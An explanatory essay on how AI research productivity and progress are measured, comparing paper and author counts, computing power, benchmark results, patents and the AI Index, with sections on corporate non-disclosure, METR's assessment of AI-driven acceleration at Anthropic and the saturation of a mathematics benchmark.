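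Another objection is that researchers also pursue goals that the chosen measure of progress leaves out, such as chips that use less energy. Clancy accepts this but doubts that it could explain such large declines in research productivity. For productivity to have stayed constant, the share of semiconductor research aimed at fitting more transistors on a chip would have had to fall from 100% to about 5%.

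### Machine learning researchers and benchmarks

Tamay Besiroglu applied the method to AI in a 2020 master's thesis. According to What's New Under the Sun, he measured effort by counting the different authors who published on a topic in Web of Science and arXiv, and progress by results on benchmarks. He had 56 measures of progress for computer vision alone.

The number of computer vision authors rose about tenfold, but results did not improve any faster, so research productivity, measured as the rate of improvement per author, fell by about 90%. The same was broadly true of natural language processing and of machine learning on graphs.

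Productivity fairly certainly fell, but the size of the decline is uncertain because author counts are a rough measure of effort. Longer author lists and the spread of arXiv made the number of authors grow faster than the amount of work. If effort grew only fivefold rather than tenfold, productivity fell by 80% instead of 90%. But author counts also leave out computing power, and researchers used far more of it each year, so total effort may have grown more than tenfold.

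*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses a different quantity, the return to research. This is the long-run growth rate of the result divided by the growth rate of effort. With a return of 1, effort that grows by 20% a year produces results that grow by 20% a year. The estimates for five kinds of software are:

| Software | Return to research | If effort grows by 20% a year, results grow by |
|---|---|---|
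| Computer chess | 0.825 | 17% |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 | 16% to 48% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 | 9% to 73% |
| Solvers for logic problems | 1.28 to 6.90 | 26% to 138% |
| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 | 5% to 62% |

The ranges are 90% intervals, and most are too wide to show whether the return is above or below 1. The data are best for chess. The survey also warns that a wrong measure of effort makes everything calculated from it unreliable.

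The return and Bloom's measure can differ greatly for the same field. In the chip industry, results grew by 35% a year and effort by about 6.8%, a return of about 5. Density doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, even though research productivity, which is Bloom's measure, fell 18-fold. Bloom's measure falls whenever growth stays steady and effort rises, however high the return.

### The same accounting inside AI companies

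Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated the return for today's leading AI companies. Their result is algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. By the estimate they use, it triples every year. Staff numbers at the companies grow two- to threefold a year and the stock of chips 3.3-fold, so they assume that effort triples too. The return is then

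ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

By Bloom's measure, research productivity in these companies falls by two thirds a year, compared with 6.8% a year for chips. The decline is steep because research effort is growing quickly. AI algorithms still improve much faster than transistor density did.

The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of development are counted, which would make the return ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1. However, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If that makes total effort grow more than threefold a year, the return is lower. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their spending among people, experiments and AI models that do research, and Cunningham and colleagues list the figures they would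 like the companies to publish.

### Papers as results and papers as effort

Besiroglu measured research effort by the number of people who write papers. Bloom and colleagues did something similar for medicine, dividing the years of life saved by the number of publications or clinical trials on each disease.

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) counts papers as a result of research, along with patents and benchmark scores. It is also reasonable to count papers as a measure of research effort, but the two uses lead to opposite conclusions. If the number of AI papers doubles while benchmark scores keep rising at the same rate, AI research has produced twice as much if papers are a result, but its productivity has halved if they are effort.

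Language models make paper counts a worse measure of research effort. If an author can write two papers in the time that one used to take, the paper count doubles for the same effort. Counting authors avoids that problem but leaves out any research the language model did.

*Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the size of author teams and the number of references per paper to argue that AI research has a growing burden of knowledge, meaning that researchers must learn more before they can contribute. It adds that AI systems would not have this burden, because they can absorb a literature almost instantly. Team sizes and reference counts have both grown, but courtesy authorship and the growth of the literature also help to explain the increases.

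### Computing power

Douglas and Verstyuk tried to separate the contributions of people and computers. They used a standard economic formula in which output *Y* depends on computing power *K* and the number of workers *L*:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

*A* is a constant that sets the scale. The exponents come from US statistics on research and development organizations, where pay accounts for about 80% of the value produced. In economic theory, an input's share of income equals its exponent if firms choose the best mix of people and machines.

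Computing power doubles about every two years because its price keeps falling. Computing power raised to the power 0.2 doubles every ten years, which is how fast papers and patents have doubled over the long run. The model therefore explains how papers can grow at a fifth of the rate of the computing power that AI researchers use. But the number of researchers also grew, which should have made output grow faster. In the last decade, papers and patents have mostly been below the model's predictions.

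An index of benchmark results grew much faster than the number of papers. Douglas and Verstyuk built the index from 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets, and it doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. It rises when a system improves on an old benchmark and also when someone introduces a new one, so part of its growth may reflect how many benchmarks researchers publish. That number is closer to a paper count than to a measure of ability.

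Their best explanation for the gap is that AI's share of all computing has grown. Revenue at Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, equaled 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. The computation used to train leading models doubled every six months over those years. If AI's total computing power had grown at that rate, the formula would give a doubling time of 2.5 years from computing alone, which matches the benchmark index but not the paper count.

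Using paper counts to measure the results of research misses most of the progress that comes from bigger computers, because a team that trains a model on ten times as much data may still write only one paper about it. If the number of authors is used to measure research effort, that progress looks like an increase in what each author achieves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up only about a third of the cost of developing a model, so a headcount leaves out most of the effort at the companies that build the best models.

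### Do the countries with the most papers lead in AI?

In the 2026 AI Index, the answer depends on how selective the measure is:

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Citations to AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 30 | 50 |
| Citations to AI patents, 2010–2024 | 29.8% | 51.9% |

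China leads in total papers and citations, while the United States leads when only the most influential work is counted. Chinese researchers wrote 2.4 times as many papers as American researchers, but American papers received about 1.5 times as many citations each, assuming the shares of papers and citations cover the same set of papers.

The countries' shares of papers are unreliable because Stanford HAI had no country for 39.3% of the 2024 papers. Among papers with a known country, China's share is 29% and the US share is 12%. For the United States to have more papers than China overall, its share of the unassigned papers would have to be 27 percentage points higher than China's, which is unlikely. The count also includes only English-language papers, so if anything it understates China's lead.

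The list of notable models has weaknesses too. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, picks models by hand for their performance, historical importance or citations. A model can qualify because many papers cite it, so the list is not fully independent of the citation graph. The number of notable models also fell from 119 in 2023 to 95 in 2025, while AI's abilities grew quickly.

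The gap between the two countries is narrower in model performance than in any of these counts. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in performance rankings, and that the two countries had traded first place several times since early 2025. One would not have predicted such a close race from China's large lead in papers or America's large lead in notable models.

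Trends in paper counts may be more useful than totals. The number of top-100 papers with American authors fell from 64 for 2021 to 46 for 2024, while the number with Chinese authors rose from 33 to 41. Over roughly the same years, Chinese models caught up with American ones. Two countries are too few to show that one trend predicts the other. The 2024 list could also change, because its papers have had little time to collect citations.

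### Companies build the models and universities write the papers

The mismatch between paper counts and notable models is greater for companies and universities than for countries. Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, universities made one alone, and companies and universities made five together. But universities produced 68.1% of the 2024 papers with a known type of institution, and companies produced 11.5%.

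This division is fairly recent. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson traced how companies came to dominate AI research. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Companies' share of the largest AI models rose much faster, from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Most of the conference papers still had no company author in 2020, so author lists alone would have made AI look like mainly a university subject.

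Companies have since become less visible among the most-cited papers. They wrote 17 of the top 100 for 2021, 19 for 2022 and only six for 2024. But Google alone contributed to seven of the top 100 for 2024 and Microsoft to five, so the count of six must exclude papers that companies wrote with universities. Some of the decline may have occurred because company researchers now publish more often with academic partners, and some because companies publish less of their best work, but these counts don't show how much each contributed.

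### What companies don't publish

Other evidence suggests that companies are disclosing less. According to Stanford HAI, the developers of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 withheld the training code, and only four released it as open source. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training time of some of their largest models. Epoch AI often has to estimate the computation used in training from the hardware or the model's performance. Lynch reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much companies disclose about their models, fell from 58 to 40 in a year. Companies often disclosed the least about the most capable models.

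An unpublished method leaves gaps in the citation graph. Suppose that B, in the example of papers A to F, was an internal company report. A would lose a citation, because nobody outside the company could see that B had built on it. D, E and F could not cite B, and if someone at a university later discovered the same method, that person would get the credit and the method would be dated to the rediscovery. A graph of published AI papers therefore tends to make university work look more original, and progress look later, than it was.

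Much of the missing research consists of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development computing power for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Even a company that published a full account of every model would probably leave out most of these experiments, including failures that might save other researchers time.

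### Inside Anthropic

In 2026, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's staff did about 15 interviews and reviewed the company's internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work.

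METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from other companies gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

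Readers cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also drew on a private version of the risk report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

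If Anthropic is right that the redacted information would help its competitors, then some of the most useful knowledge about AI research has been left out of papers because it is useful. A bibliometric study of Anthropic would count only its published papers, so it would not include this work.

The estimate also bears on whether ideas are getting harder to find. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR has seen no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is consistent with Bloom's results, because progress can speed up while research productivity falls, as long as effort grows fast enough. At Anthropic, part of that effort now comes from AI.

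Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much AI would have to contribute to research for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. The product of three numbers would have to exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which they put at 1. The second is how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort. The third is the number of points gained by multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.72, which they put at 6.5. Each point must therefore raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is rising. If AI contributes on this scale, the number of authors on a paper doesn't measure the effort behind it well.

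### A benchmark that lasted 14 months

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to test AI models. When Epoch AI launched its hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026).

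At the average growth rate in the AI Index, the number of AI papers would rise by about 10% in the 14 months AI models took to nearly finish Tier 4. Their gain in mathematical ability could not have been inferred from the paper count.

The comparison is slightly biased against paper counts because the AI Index series ends before Tier 4 began. The number of papers under review at ICLR more than doubled in a year, but this count is no better a sign of progress, because most of those papers had nothing to do with the model that solved the mathematics.

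A paper count adds up everyone's output, while a benchmark records the best result anyone has achieved. One company can raise the best score from 5% to 97.6% while hundreds of thousands of researchers write papers about other things. The number of papers could also double because more people have taken up AI, without any improvement in the best score.

A benchmark score is also hard to convert into the growth rate that the formula for research productivity needs. Between the two dates, the share of problems solved rose about 20-fold, while the share left unsolved fell about 40-fold. An economist would get a different productivity depending on which of these they used as the result. Epoch AI has also declared Tier 4 saturated, so its scores can no longer show whether a new model is better than GPT-6 Astra.

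One benchmark also does not represent all of AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve AI and tend to involve easily checked answers, from the broad abilities that matter for the economy. Narrow abilities can rise sharply without an equal rise in broad ones. Mathematics problems with definite answers are closer to the narrow kind, and METR's estimate also covers well-specified tasks. According to Lynch, the same edition of the AI Index that reported large gains elsewhere also reported that robots succeeded in only 12% of real household tasks.

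Researchers can also tune a system to a benchmark. A benchmark that everyone tries to beat is a target as well as a measure, like citation counts at a university that rewards citations. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) argues that benchmarking prepared the way for deep learning, and notes that AI researchers succeeded with methods very different from those of other sciences.

### What papers record and benchmarks don't

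Benchmarks measure what the best systems can do, but reveal very little about the people and institutions behind AI or who else can use the results. Papers are better evidence of who takes part. Author lists show that many newcomers have come from medicine and engineering, and that India accounted for 7.6% of AI papers in 2024, slightly more than the United States. The shift of model-building from universities to companies is also visible partly because papers list their authors' employers.

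Paper counts also reflect the spread of AI to other fields, which benchmarks don't measure. When a chemist adopts a neural network and publishes the results, the paper count rises but the network's benchmark scores stay the same. Lynch reports that the number of AI-related publications in the natural, physical and life sciences rose by 26–28% in a year, about four times the 6.3% growth in AI papers within computer science. Keyword searches may inflate the figure, and a paper that uses AI may not use it well.

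The published literature is also the part of AI research that anyone can build on. If a company keeps a method secret, its model may lead on benchmarks without researchers elsewhere learning how it works. A fall in the number of company papers among the most cited is therefore worth tracking even if the companies' models keep improving, because it may mean that less knowledge is public.

Patents are a partial substitute, because an inventor must describe an invention to protect it. The number of AI patents granted each year rose from 3,866 in 2010 to 131,121 in 2024, doubling every 2.8 years. That rate happens to match the growth of Douglas and Verstyuk's benchmark index, but patent counts are weak evidence of progress. China granted or received most of the recent patents, and 44% of Chinese AI patents have no citations after ten years, compared with 19% of American ones. Patent citations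 are also biased, because inventors in every country mostly cite patents from their own.

Finally, the literature covers a much longer period than any benchmark. FrontierMath's hardest tier was useful for 14 months, and earlier tests such as the MNIST collection of handwritten digits also ended with near-perfect scores. No test could have meaningfully measured both a 1980s expert system and a 2026 language model. Papers on both belong to the same citation graph, so a historian can follow how researchers moved from one to the other, even though the graph can't show how much better the later system is.
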